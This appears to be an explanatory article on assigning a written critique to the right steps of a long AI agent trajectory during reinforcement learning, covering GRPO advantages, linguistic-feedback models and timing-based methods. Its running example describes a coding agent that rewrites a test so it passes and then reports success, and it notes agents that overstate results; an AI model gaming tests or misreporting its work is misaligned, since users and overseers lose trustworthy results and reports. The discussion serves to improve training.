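# Assigning a free-form critique to the right steps of a long agent trajectory

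## The problem: one paragraph of criticism, hundreds of actions

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands and editing files. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next, and continues until it ends the attempt. Developers train such agents partly by trial and error. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score is usually one number for the whole attempt, based, for instance, on whether the finished code passes its tests.

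A person who has watched the agent work can give more than a score. They can write a paragraph about which choice was careless and which message misled them. This free-form prose is a critique, and its writer is the critic. Critics seldom give the number of the action they mean, and an agent may have taken several hundred, so a person or program first has to work out which actions each remark is about, a step called attribution. Misattribution occurs when training penalizes or rewards an action that the remark was not about, or that did not cause the fault.

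In reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error, this general problem is known as credit assignment. A chess player who loses after sixty moves knows from the result that something went wrong, but has almost no idea which move was the mistake. A critique makes this easier because a human has already done part of the diagnosis. But the diagnosis is in English, which adds the problem of working out which actions it refers to.

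### A bug fix in 40 steps

Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a date bug and finishes in 40 steps. Most are routine, such as opening a file or searching for a function name, but five stand out.

| Step | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 6 | Assumed a time zone without reading the configuration |
| 14 | Edited the parser, the code that turns text into dates |
| 22 | Rewrote a test so that it passes |
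| 31 | Ran the full test suite and saw a failure |
| 38 | Reported success |

The person who asked for the fix then writes:

> You changed the tests instead of fixing the bug. You should have read the config first. And your summary made me think it was done.

The complaints are fair, and a colleague who had followed the work would understand them immediately. But these 25 words cover 40 steps and include no step numbers, and the second sentence is about something the agent never did.

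### From a score to a weight update

An episode's trajectory is the ordered record of every observation the agent received (file contents, error messages, test results) and every action it took. A step is one action, either a message or a tool call, with the reasoning that led to it. A tool call is a request to run a program, such as a file search or a shell command. Many papers call a trajectory a "rollout" and a step a "turn".

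The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. At step 6, the policy might have assigned 0.7 to assuming a time zone and 0.2 to opening the configuration file. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so in practice training raises or lowers the probability of each token the agent wrote.

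The simplest training signal is an outcome reward, one score for the whole episode, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Real systems add to it. Cursor makes an AI code editor, and its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model rewarded for correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice. The report also describes rewards and penalties for the model's behavior, including a penalty for making a to-do list and leaving its items unfinished.

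A reward means little until the training procedure sets it against an expectation, since success on a task that the agent always solves is no news. Hence the advantage, the number that determines how far training should raise or lower the probability of an action compared with the policy's usual behaviour. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course on reinforcement learning, gives the exact definition:

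$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. V(s) is the expected reward from s when the policy picks that action too. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time from s overall, but 50% of the time when it reads the configuration there, then reading the configuration has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

Nobody knows these expectations for a language model at work in a codebase, so training methods estimate them. Some train a second large network for the purpose. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which papers from the autumn of 2026 still take as their starting point, does without one. It runs a group of attempts at the same task and uses their average reward as the expectation. If G attempts earn the rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of attempt i is

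$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Suppose the agent attempts the date bug eight times and succeeds three times, so the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Subtracting the mean from each reward gives 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 for each success and 0 − 0.375 = −0.375 for each failure. The upward and downward pushes balance, because three times 0.625 equals five times 0.375. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that they balance in every group.

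The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here that is 0.484, so dividing by it would turn the two numbers into 1.29 and −0.77. Cursor leaves out this division, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticized for giving some tasks more weight than others merely because of how hard they are.

The advantage then reaches the weights as a multiplier. For every token there is a direction in which to nudge the weights so that this token becomes more likely in its context, and training multiplies that direction by the advantage. *DRACO* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, spells out the effect: a positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it untouched. Up to scaling, attempt i contributes

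$$A_i \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(\text{token}_t \mid \text{everything before it})$$

A_i is outside the sum over the tokens t. Mishra and colleagues state the consequence as a theorem: when the only reward comes at the end, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive idea or to filler. The advantage applies only to text the agent wrote, because training masks out the observations from the environment, as Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Cursor also applies the final reward to the summaries that its model writes for itself when an episode outgrows the context window.

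The 40-step episode left the bug in place, so it is one of the five failures, and every token the agent wrote gets −0.375. That seems right for the guess about the time zone, the rewritten test and the false report. But step 31, where the agent ran the full test suite, also gets −0.375, even though it was probably the most sensible step in the episode.

Bad actions can also be rewarded. If the scoring program had run only the test that the agent rewrote at step 22, this episode would have counted as a success. With four successes in eight episodes, everything in this one, including the rewriting of the test, would have received an advantage of +0.5.

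### Why the signal weakens as episodes grow

GRPO can still work without judging any single step correctly, as long as good habits appear more often in successes than in failures over many groups. Suppose the agent reads the configuration in all three successful attempts and in one failed one. The net credit for that habit is roughly 3 × 0.625 − 0.375 = 1.5, so reading the configuration becomes more likely, as it should. The sum is only approximate because the agent words the habit differently each time. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, calls uniform credit a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories.

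Eight attempts are a small sample, though. If the agent happens to run the full test suite in two of the successes and four of the failures, the pushes add up to 2 × 0.625 − 4 × 0.375 = −0.25, and training makes a good habit rarer. More attempts would average out such coincidences, but each one requires running a complete episode.

More attempts don't help with a habit that they all share, because the pushes cancel: 3 × 0.625 − 5 × 0.375 = 0. An agent that always overstates its results gets roughly no correction for it from the outcome reward. And when all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero. *ProCAP* (2026), a November paper, lists this as one of GRPO's two main limitations in long tasks, the other being that its credit within an episode is "completely flat". When all eight attempts fail, a critic could still write a useful paragraph about any one of them.

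The problem gets worse as trajectories get longer. By Zhang's figures, an answer to a grade-school mathematics problem takes 200 to 800 tokens in a single turn, while an episode on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software projects, takes 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. The episode still gets only one outcome reward, and Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Credit* that this reward has to supervise more turns as the trajectory grows.

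An agent's steps also differ in kind far more than the lines of a calculation do. Choosing the wrong tool can make an episode fail, while clumsy formatting does almost no harm, yet uniform credit gives both the same weight. Zhang at one point estimates that the variance (random scatter) of the training signal grows in proportion to the number of turns. He later cautions that no multiplier based on length alone holds everywhere, because the variance also depends on the baseline and on the trajectories the agent produces. The survey also cites an experiment in which agents with only end-of-episode feedback settled into repetitive, safe behaviour, but only as evidence that this can happen.

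Cursor's May 2026 announcement, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, describes this difficulty in training a commercial agent, whose episodes can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. In its example, an agent calls an unavailable tool, receives a "Tool not found" error, and goes on to make valid calls. One error among hundreds of calls hardly changes the final reward, which Cursor calls "a noisy signal for where it went wrong". Cursor finds this reward especially limiting for local faults such as a bad tool call, a confusing explanation or a breach of style. Two of the three complaints about the date fix concern local faults, namely the skipped configuration file and the misleading summary.

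Strengthening the penalty for a tool error would not help, as an example with invented numbers shows, since Cursor gives none. Suppose a failed tool call lowers the reward by 0.01, all eight attempts solve the task, and only one contains such a call. The mean reward is 0.99875, so every token in that attempt gets an advantage of only −0.00875. Dividing by the standard deviation would change this to about −2.65, a large penalty that would apply equally to the invalid call and the hundreds of valid ones. (Cursor doesn't divide because doing so inflates small differences between equally correct attempts.) Discouraging only the invalid call requires knowing where it is. Cursor's remedy is to insert a short hint at the faulty step, which also requires finding that step first.

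### Read, place, check, update

The critique of the date fix provides much of the information that the outcome reward lacks. It identifies the rewritten test and the misleading summary as problems, and includes no objection to running the test suite. Getting from the critique to the weights takes four stages.

The first step is to split the paragraph into separate claims and work out what each one means. For example, "You changed the tests instead of fixing the bug" contains two claims, that the agent altered a test and that the bug is still there. Only the first describes something the agent did.

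Then somebody has to assign each claim to one or more steps. The complaint about the summary is easy to assign to step 38. The complaint about the configuration matches no action, because the agent never opened the file. Step 6, where the agent guessed instead, is the natural choice, but step 14, where it began editing the parser without having checked, is also defensible. Few people want to reread 40 steps, let alone 400, so a judge often does this work. The judge is a language model that assesses the steps or decides which of them a fault belongs to.

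A critique can be placed at a step that looks right but did not cause the failure, so the placement needs checking. For example, the configuration file may name the same time zone that the agent assumed, and the bug may lie elsewhere. Reading the file would then have been good practice but would not have changed the outcome. One way to check is to restart the agent from step 6, have it read the file, and count how often it now succeeds. Zhang also distinguishes agents that choose badly with the information they have from agents that lack the information and cannot get it, a difference that a critic writing in hindsight can easily miss. The agent in the example could have got the information by reading the file.

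The final stage is the update, which requires only a small change to the formula. A separate advantage for each step replaces the single A_i, so step 22 can receive a negative value while step 31 receives zero or better. *DRACO* makes this replacement and keeps GRPO's rewards and group comparison, but its step values come from rubrics, which are lists of criteria, rather than from a critique. Process reward models, which score individual steps, can also supply these values.

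Errors carry over from one stage to the next, and later stages can't easily repair a claim that the first one garbled. Confidently crediting or blaming the wrong step may do more harm than the flat −0.375 it replaces. Published research also covers the stages unevenly. Most experiments use model-written critiques or look for the cause of a failure without any critique, so it is unclear how well their results apply to a paragraph typed by an annoyed user.

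## What the words of a critique refer to

A remark about an agent can refer to one action, the whole attempt, an action the agent never took, or a kind of behaviour the critic dislikes wherever it occurs. The reader has to work out which of these the critic means before looking for a step.

### Evaluative, imperative and descriptive remarks

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) studies people teaching each other a simple video game. It splits each utterance into a sentiment, which is a number for how positive or negative the utterance is, and a target, which is what the sentiment is about. It takes three forms of feedback from research on how human teachers talk, and each form has its own kind of target.

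Evaluative feedback, such as "Good job", refers to what the learner has just done, so its target is the whole trajectory. Imperative feedback, such as "You should have gone to the living room", refers to an action the learner should have taken, which may not appear in the trajectory. Descriptive feedback, such as "I think Yellow is bad", refers to a feature, a property that many situations and actions can share.

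The mathematics assumes that the teacher privately attaches a weight to every feature, positive for things they like and negative for things they dislike. The reward for an action is the sum of the weights of its features, and the learner tries to recover the weights from the teacher's words. A grounding function sorts the utterance u into one of the three forms, which determines the target **f**, a list with one number per feature:

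$$\mathbf{f} = \begin{cases} n_\phi(\tau) & \text{if } u \text{ is evaluative} \\ n_\phi(G(u,S,A)) & \text{if } u \text{ is imperative} \\ I(u,\phi) & \text{if } u \text{ is descriptive} \end{cases}$$

Here τ is the trajectory, and n_φ counts how often each feature occurs. G selects the situations and actions that the utterance refers to from all the possible ones, S and A. I puts a 1 next to each feature that the utterance names and a 0 next to the rest. The learner then treats the sentiment ζ as a noisy measurement of the weights **w** in the target:

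$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{f}^\top \mathbf{w},\ \sigma^2)$$

This is Bayesian linear regression. The learner starts with an estimate of every weight and a measure of its uncertainty, and each remark shifts the estimates and reduces the uncertainty.

A version with only two features, pink and yellow, is small enough to work by hand. In the paper's settings each weight starts at 0 with a variance of 25, which means that the learner expects most weights to lie between −10 and 10, and the noise σ² is 0.5. Suppose the learner collects three pink objects and one yellow one, and the teacher writes "Not a good move", which the paper scores at −10. The remark is evaluative, so the target is the counts (3, 1), rescaled to (0.75, 0.25) so that they add up to one. The new estimate for feature k is

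$$w_k = \frac{25\, f_k\, \zeta}{25 \sum_j f_j^2 + 0.5}$$

The denominator is 25 × 0.625 + 0.5 = 16.125. The estimate for pink becomes 25 × 0.75 × (−10) / 16.125 = −11.6, and the estimate for yellow becomes −3.9.

Pink gets three times as much blame as yellow only because there was more of it. If the teacher then adds "I think Yellow is bad", which the paper scores at −16, the target is yellow alone, and a second update moves yellow to −15.7. The update also raises pink to −7.8, although the teacher did not mention it, because yellow now accounts for part of the earlier complaint.

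By the same arithmetic, if a coding agent's trajectory contained 20 file searches and one rewritten test, a first remark of "bad job" would put 20 times as much blame on searching as on rewriting the test. A descriptive remark about rewritten tests would correctly put all the blame on the rewrite.

### What people said, and how well programs understood it

Sumers and colleagues recruited 104 pairs of people online. In each of ten episodes, one player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the other player, the teacher, could see the values, and afterwards the teacher typed whatever seemed useful.

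Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of the episodes, descriptive feedback in 34% and imperative feedback in 6%, and some episodes contained more than one form. Teachers tended to start by describing the valuable shapes and to switch to praise and criticism as the learner improved. The paper attributes the scarcity of imperatives to the game, where describing good objects is easier than spelling out the best route. Code reviews may well have a different mix, since reviewers can easily write "you should have".

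Another 148 people then each taught one of three programs. The "literal" learner applied the method above. The "pragmatic" learner also assumed that a teacher who names something without giving an opinion ("pink circles") is recommending it, and that features the teacher leaves out are not worth pursuing. The third program was a small neural network trained on the conversations between the human pairs. Averaged over the ten episodes, the literal learner earned 34.7% of the highest possible score, the neural network 35.0% and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their own scores, earned 44.3%.

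Guessing what the teachers left unsaid therefore closed most of the gap between the literal program and a person. But those guesses suit a game in which teachers point out good things. A program that takes neutral remarks as recommendations could read "You changed the tests instead of fixing the bug" as advice to change more tests, because the sentence contains no openly negative word.

The game also leaves out much of what makes long trajectories difficult. A learner had time to reach only one corner of the screen, so each episode amounted to a single choice among 124 combinations of objects. The order of collection did not matter, and no early mistake could cause a later one. The researchers also knew the features in advance, so they could list every colour and shape, add synonyms such as "magenta", and find them with a text search. Nobody has such a list for software work, where "careless"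 might refer to an unread file, a hasty edit or a missing check.

### How far a correction reaches

A weight learned for a feature applies to every action with that feature, in this episode and in later ones. A strongly negative weight on "rewrites a test" would correctly penalize step 22 of the date fix, but it would also penalize a rewrite that another user had asked for. The reader of a critique therefore has to decide how general a remark is, as well as what it is about.

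*Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023) studies this problem with a simulated agent that hears remarks such as "no, do it quickly". The agent assumes that a correction is true, concerns its latest action and denies some aspect of it. It can therefore infer that the action was not quick, even if it has never encountered the word "quickly" before. But if the agent was handling a red square, the teacher may mean that it should handle all red things quickly, all squares quickly, or only red squares quickly. The agent considers all three rules and adjusts its confidence in each as it hears more remarks.

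"You should have read the config first" is just as ambiguous. It could apply before every edit, before edits involving dates, or only in this project. The agent's most useful assumption is that a critique refers to its latest action, but this fails when the critique arrives after 40 steps. The latest action was the report at step 38 or something after it, and most of the complaints are about earlier work.

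A correction can also refer to future steps. In *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections* (2022), a simulated robot that touches the wrong object receives a correction, which the software attaches to the original goal for the rest of the episode. The correction changes what the robot should do next without assigning blame to a past step. People working with a coding agent write many such remarks. "Use the other branch" may be a complaint about a mistake or a new instruction from someone who has changed their mind. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) describes later work by Sumers and colleagues that separates instructions, which give information about the policy, from descriptions, which give information about the reward.

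When an imperative does concern the past, it has the advantage of suggesting a replacement action. In *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) let a user stop a robot arm and type what it should have done. A language model then picks the movement that best fits the remark from a list of possible movements, and training substitutes it for what the robot did just before the stop.

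Detailed remarks helped more than short ones. On a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a rod, the trained robot succeeded 59.0% of the time when the language model was given detailed directions ("move to the left to grasp…"), 48.7% when it was given short remarks ("move closer to…") and 44.0% when it was given none. The results varied a good deal between training runs, and the differences were small on the easiest task. On a threading task, short remarks were no better than none (both 51.0%), while detailed ones reached 60.5%.

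### Splitting the critique into claims

These methods mostly handle one short remark at a time, but a critique usually contains several. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to split each critique into "aspects", each made up of a behaviour, the feedback on it, and a positive or negative sign. One user wrote that an agent had produced a consistent holiday plan but froze in the last few minutes. The model turned this into a positive aspect about the planning and a negative one about the freezing, and linked each to the part of the trajectory it described. Most critiques yielded only one or two aspects, and the longest yielded about five.

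Human reviewers checked 40 of these links in each of five collections of trajectories and judged 95% fully correct on average. In four collections, the critics were authors of the paper and had been told to point to specific behaviour and avoid general comments. The fifth contained comments from people who had used an agent themselves, and reviewers also judged 95% of its links fully correct. That is encouraging for ordinary prose, but the reviewers were checking links that a model had proposed. They may have accepted a plausible link where a reader starting from nothing would have chosen a different part.

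The critique of the date fix yields four claims:

| Claim | What it concerns | Matching step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent altered a test | An action | 22 |
| The bug is still there | The result | None |
| The agent should have read the configuration first | An action it did not take | None, though 6 and 14 are candidates |
| The summary gave a false impression | A report | 38 |

Only the altered test fits the simple picture in which a critic describes an action and a reader finds it.

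**Omissions.** A critique can refer to something the agent failed to do, such as reading the configuration file. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that traces user complaints to their causes and includes "missing action" as a possible explanation. The system records a missing action without a step number and links it to the steps it harmed.

Their worked example is similar to the date fix. At step 5 an agent says it doesn't need to inspect the configuration and assumes a value of 40. It reuses the number at step 12 and presents a wrong result at step 20, and the user replies, "The configuration specifies 42. Why did you use 40?" This omission is easy to find because the agent announced it. An agent that guesses silently leaves no such sentence, and the file could have been read at any point before the edit at step 14.

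Sometimes no step is at fault. In *TRACE*, Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) study agents that rely on reference documents. They point out that a user's correction looks much the same whether the documents lack a fact or contain an outdated version of it. Their system chose the right repair for such faults 33% of the time without opening the documents and 83% of the time after reading them. If the configuration file in the date fix were outdated, reading it would not have helped, and penalizing step 6 would teach the agent little about getting dates right.

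A critique can also refer to a pattern of behavior, as in "You kept searching for the same function." If the agent ran the search five times, the first search was reasonable and the fault lies in the repetition, so penalizing all five steps equally would discourage searching in general. Other patterns have no countable instances. One critic quoted in *AutoLibra* complained that an agent had "too much autonomy to decide what to do on its own".

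Zhu and colleagues group similar aspects from many critiques into criteria, such as avoiding redundant actions, and have a language model rate each whole trajectory as good, bad or not applicable on each criterion. This preserves the critic's meaning without assigning it to one step, but it leaves the problem of dividing the trajectory's ratings among its steps.

**Results.** A critique such as "The bug is still there" adds little to an outcome reward of 0. Everyday verdicts on a coding agent's work are often no more specific. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) gives two examples, a reviewer's approval and the merging of a proposed change into a project. Neither makes clear which parts of the trajectory were responsible.

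A complaint that describes the wrong result, such as "the dates are an hour off", is much more useful than "it doesn't work" because it can give a system something to trace. Zhao and colleagues rewrite each correction as "Expected X but got Y" and have a language model work backwards from the final answer to the earliest point that does not fit. On 60 synthetic conversations with at most 16 recorded events each, this method found the source 72.7% of the time. Jiang and colleagues look for earlier steps that share words, numbers or file names with the complaint, so if a user mentions "40", their system can search for it.

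**Reports.** "Your summary made me think it was done" is about the agent's report to the user. If training assigns this criticism to the failed repair, the agent learns that failing is bad, which the outcome reward already teaches, and learns nothing about admitting failure. The criticism belongs to step 38, however hard the bug was to fix.

A system built to find hidden causes can assign a critique to the wrong step when the critique is about the report itself. Jiang and colleagues label a step that displays an error to the user as a "manifestation" and cap its score for having introduced the error. The cap makes sense when the error is a wrong number that the agent calculated earlier. But when the fault is in the report itself, the step that displays it also introduced it, so the cap limits the score of the correct step.

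### When the critic is mistaken

The first sentence of the critique is also partly unfair. The agent did change a test, but it had already edited the parser at step 14. The sentence is true if "instead of fixing the bug" means that the repair failed, but false if it means that the agent never tried. A reader who takes every sentence as fact may penalize the agent for something it did not do.

In *Knowing When to Yield*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a household agent in a text-based simulation treats a correction as a set of claims to check. The agent's observations may confirm a claim, contradict it or leave it unknown. The agent then accepts the claim, rejects it, looks for evidence or asks the speaker, choosing the option with the lowest expected cost. It can accept one claim in a correction and reject another.

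In one example, a simulated user says that the saltshaker is at cabinet 2, where the agent has not looked. Accepting or rejecting the claim without checking has an expected cost of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking. The agent looks, finds a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

The rules for negative evidence also work well for critiques. Under these rules, an agent does not treat a claim as false just because it has seen no support for the claim, and it concludes that an object is absent only after seeing a complete list of what the place contains. A trajectory is a complete list of the agent's actions, so a program can confirm, for example, that the agent never opened a configuration file, as long as it also checks that no other command printed the file's contents. But whether "the bug is still there" is true remains unknown until somebody runs the tests.

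When the system also used knowledge of where objects are usually found, it judged 98.8% of the claims correctly in one set of 340 scenarios and 98.7% in another set of 308. But the speakers were simulated, and the system received each claim already separated from its sentence. Every claim was also about an object's location, which the agent could go and check. Whether a summary was misleading is partly a matter of judgement, and the user who was misled has better evidence about it than the log provides.

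### Four answers to "which step?"

Even a true claim with a clear meaning can refer to several steps. Suppose the agent's guess at step 6 was wrong. The critic's first sentence was "You changed the tests instead of fixing the bug," and there are four reasonable ways to ask which step it concerns.

| Question | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which step did the critic mean? | 22 | The agent rewrote a test |
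| Where did the fault become visible? | 31 | The full test suite failed |
| Which step caused the fault? | 6 | The agent guessed the wrong time zone |
| Where would a correction teach most? | Perhaps 32 | The agent had seen the failure and could still investigate it |

It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. *AutoLibra*'s reviewers checked whether the model had found the behaviour a critic described. Most research on failed trajectories instead looks for the cause, often a decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the episode succeed.

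The cause seems much harder to find. On 50 telecommunications trajectories, each with a real user complaint, Jiang and colleagues' system found at least one of the annotated causes 47% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the 95% in *AutoLibra*, because the tasks differ and approving a proposed link is easier than matching an annotated step. Still, a system that reliably finds what a critique refers to may often miss the cause of the problem.

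Which step is most useful to correct depends on the agent. Step 6 is a good candidate if the agent already reads the configuration in some of its attempts, because training can then reinforce that behavior. Correcting step 32 could help more broadly, because an agent that learns to investigate a failing test suite can recover from many kinds of wrong guesses, not just those about time zones.

The robot experiments of Liu and colleagues are a reason not to rely on recovery alone. When users physically guided the robot out of trouble, a robot that imitated the whole recording learned to recover but also learned the mistake. In their example, it would keep dropping the object. Also replacing the faulty movements raised success on two tasks with a physical arm from 35.3% to 73.5% and from 52.9% to 70.6%, with each figure based on one training run and 34 attempts. The experiments compared correcting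 a mistake with imitating it, so they do not show that the mistake is generally the best place to teach.

A complaint about a bad result belongs to the step that caused it, because penalizing the step where the failure appeared would discourage the agent from running the tests. If the complaint is about conduct, it belongs to the step the critic meant, whether or not that step affected the outcome. Rewriting the test at step 22 did not cause the time zone bug, so searching only for the cause would miss that step, but the user has good reason to want the agent to stop rewriting tests that way.

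## Placing feedback by when it is given

The simplest rule is to assign feedback to whatever the agent has just done, regardless of the feedback's content. A dog trainer who says "good" as the dog sits relies on the same rule. This rule works well when a person watches the agent and reacts immediately.

### Reaction times

Experiments in which people train agents by pressing buttons have long used the rule. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a person watches an agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict the key presses and chooses the action with the highest predicted approval.

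One of their tasks was Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so TAMER spread each key press over several recent ones. It assumes that the trainer was reacting to one action, and gives each action credit equal to the probability that it was the one. If f is the distribution of human reaction delays, an action that began tᵢ seconds before the key press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it gets the credit

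$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. Suppose the trainer presses the approval key just as an action ends:

| Action | Time before the key press | Part within 0.2–0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0–0.15 s | None | 0 |
| Second latest | 0.15–0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30–0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
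| Fourth latest | 0.45–0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The latest action gets no credit because the trainer had no time to react to it. If the key press counts as +1 and the program predicted 0.2 for this mixture of actions, the error is 0.8. The program divides the correction in proportion to the credits, so the four actions get 0, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30, each multiplied by a learning rate.

In the other task, the computer game Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece a second and trainers could judge each placement. Nine people trained agents that cleared 65.89 lines per game on average by the third game. Some methods that learned without a human cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games.

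Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer does most of the credit assignment, because a person can consider an action's long-term effects before giving feedback. They left open what to do when a trainer can't see some of the behaviour or when its results come late. Later work allowed for longer delays but did not resolve these cases. *Deep TAMER* (2017), which applied the method to the video game Bowling, tried delays of up to four seconds.

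### Feedback as a comment on the current policy

TAMER treats a key press as a label for how good an action is, regardless of how the agent usually behaves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed that people's feedback does depend on the agent's usual behavior. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares. In the first two episodes, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third, every dog took the same passable route, and the researchers compared how participants reacted to the first step of that route.

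Trainers praised or punished the same step depending on what they had come to expect. On a scale from −50 to 50, those who had seen a bad dog gave it 9.8 on average, those who had seen a passable dog gave it −18.3, and those who had seen a good dog gave it −10.8.

COACH uses the feedback directly as an estimate of the advantage, because both depend on the current policy. This also avoids a failure seen in TAMER. When the researchers gave a robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball and later a single reward for the same behavior, TAMER treated the single reward as a lower rating and the robot moved away. Under COACH, any reward strengthens the action.

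A written critique probably depends on the critic's expectations too. Someone who has spent weeks watching an agent skip its tests may praise it for running one test file, while someone used to full test runs may complain about the same step. Critiques of an older policy can therefore mislead the training of a better one, even when every remark is assigned to the right step.

COACH handles delay by assigning feedback to the action taken 0.198 seconds earlier, which is six steps back on a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of past actions in which each action's weight shrinks by a factor λ at every step. COACH uses λ = 0.95 for ordinary rewards and punishments, so an action loses half its weight in less than half a second. It uses λ = 0.9999 for a special larger reward, so that one signal can reinforce a long sequence of actions. One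 of the paper's authors used these signals to teach a robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes.

A trace applied to the 40-step date fix would put more of the blame for a late complaint on recent steps. With λ = 0.95 and no delay, step 40 has a weight of 1, and each earlier step has a weight of 0.95 raised to its distance from the end. The guess about the time zone at step 6 gets 0.17, the rewritten test at step 22 gets 0.40, and the full test run at step 31 gets 0.63, even though it was the most sensible of the three.

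### The next message as the verdict

Language-model agents act slowly enough that feedback can be matched to a step without calculating reaction time. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains an agent while people use it. The system treats whatever comes back after a step, whether a user's reply or a tool's output, as evidence about that step.

A judge receives the step and what followed, and votes +1 if the step seems to have worked, −1 if it seems to have failed and 0 if the evidence is unclear. The system can collect several votes and take the majority, so votes of +1, +1 and −1 give a score of +1. In the experiments with general-purpose agents, the judge voted three times on each step in graphical interfaces and once in the other settings.

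The judge also decides whether the reply contains a useful correction. "Thanks, looks good" supports a score but contains no correction. The judge condenses any correction into a hint of one to three sentences, and training moves the policy towards what it would have written at that step if it had seen the hint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) shows the model the follow-up message itself, such as "I said YES or NO only", instead of a separate hint. Comparing the model's probabilities with and without that message indicates which words of the previous response to discourage, but the method still assumes that the feedback is about the previous response.

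Wang and colleagues tested their system with simulated users who had homework tasks and fixed preferences. For example, a simulated student disliked bold text and numbered lists, and a simulated teacher wanted warmer comments. With both scores and hints, the agent needed an average of 10.3 sessions before its first reply satisfied these preferences, compared with 14.1 for scores alone and 29.7 for hints alone. But the simulated users were complaining about the response they had just read, so the experiment hardly tests whether the system can assign feedback to the right step.

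The system also scored the steps of longer tasks with no user involved. Adding these scores to the outcome reward raised success from 0.19 to 0.25 on mathematics problems solved with tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 on tasks in graphical interfaces. These gains suggest that immediate results contain useful information about a step, but they are not evidence of which steps human remarks belong to.

### When the reply comes too late

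One of the paper's examples of a correction is "you should have checked the file first." If the agent answered a question in a single message without opening the file, the rule correctly puts this hint where the agent sees it before answering. Training then makes the agent more likely to check.

If the agent worked for 40 steps before the user replied, the hint goes to step 40. Training then encourages the agent to open the file after the work is over, when it should have done so before the edit at step 14, perhaps as early as step 6. The judge for personal agents can't correct this because it receives one response and what followed, but none of the earlier steps.

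The steps in between get scores from tool outputs. The same instructions tell the judge to score a successful, error-free output positively, and to score an error or failure caused by the agent's action negatively. If the tools returned what one would expect, a judge that followed these instructions literally would score the date fix roughly as follows:

| Step | What came back | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
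| 14: edited the parser | The file was saved | +1 |
| 22: rewrote a test | The test passed | +1 |
| 31: ran the full test suite | A test failed | −1 |
| 40: finished the episode | The user's critique | −1 |

Step 22, which rewrote the test, receives a reward, while step 31, which ran the tests honestly, receives a penalty. A careful judge might not penalize step 31, since running the tests did not cause the failure, but it could not tell from the output of step 22 that the agent had weakened the test. The complaint about the summary is also assigned to a step two away from the right one. For agents that solve mathematics problems with tools, the system does show the judge the trajectory so far, which would help with step 22 but not with the critique, which still arrives only at the end.

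The instructions also tell the judge to treat any request for a change as negative feedback. A user who writes "use the other branch" after changing their mind would therefore lower the score of a step that followed the original request correctly.

A timing rule can't match the claims in a critique to different steps if the critique is written after the episode, because its claims about the test, the configuration file and the summary all arrive at once. TAMER's window would also have closed minutes before the critic finished writing.

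### Charging everything since the last message

One method assigns a user's reply to all the agent's steps since the user's previous message. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this for customer-service agents, which may make several tool calls between user messages. A confirmation or requested information scores +1, a challenge or request for clarification scores −1, and a vague reply scores 0. Training compares these scores across attempts at the same task and adds the result to the outcome advantage.

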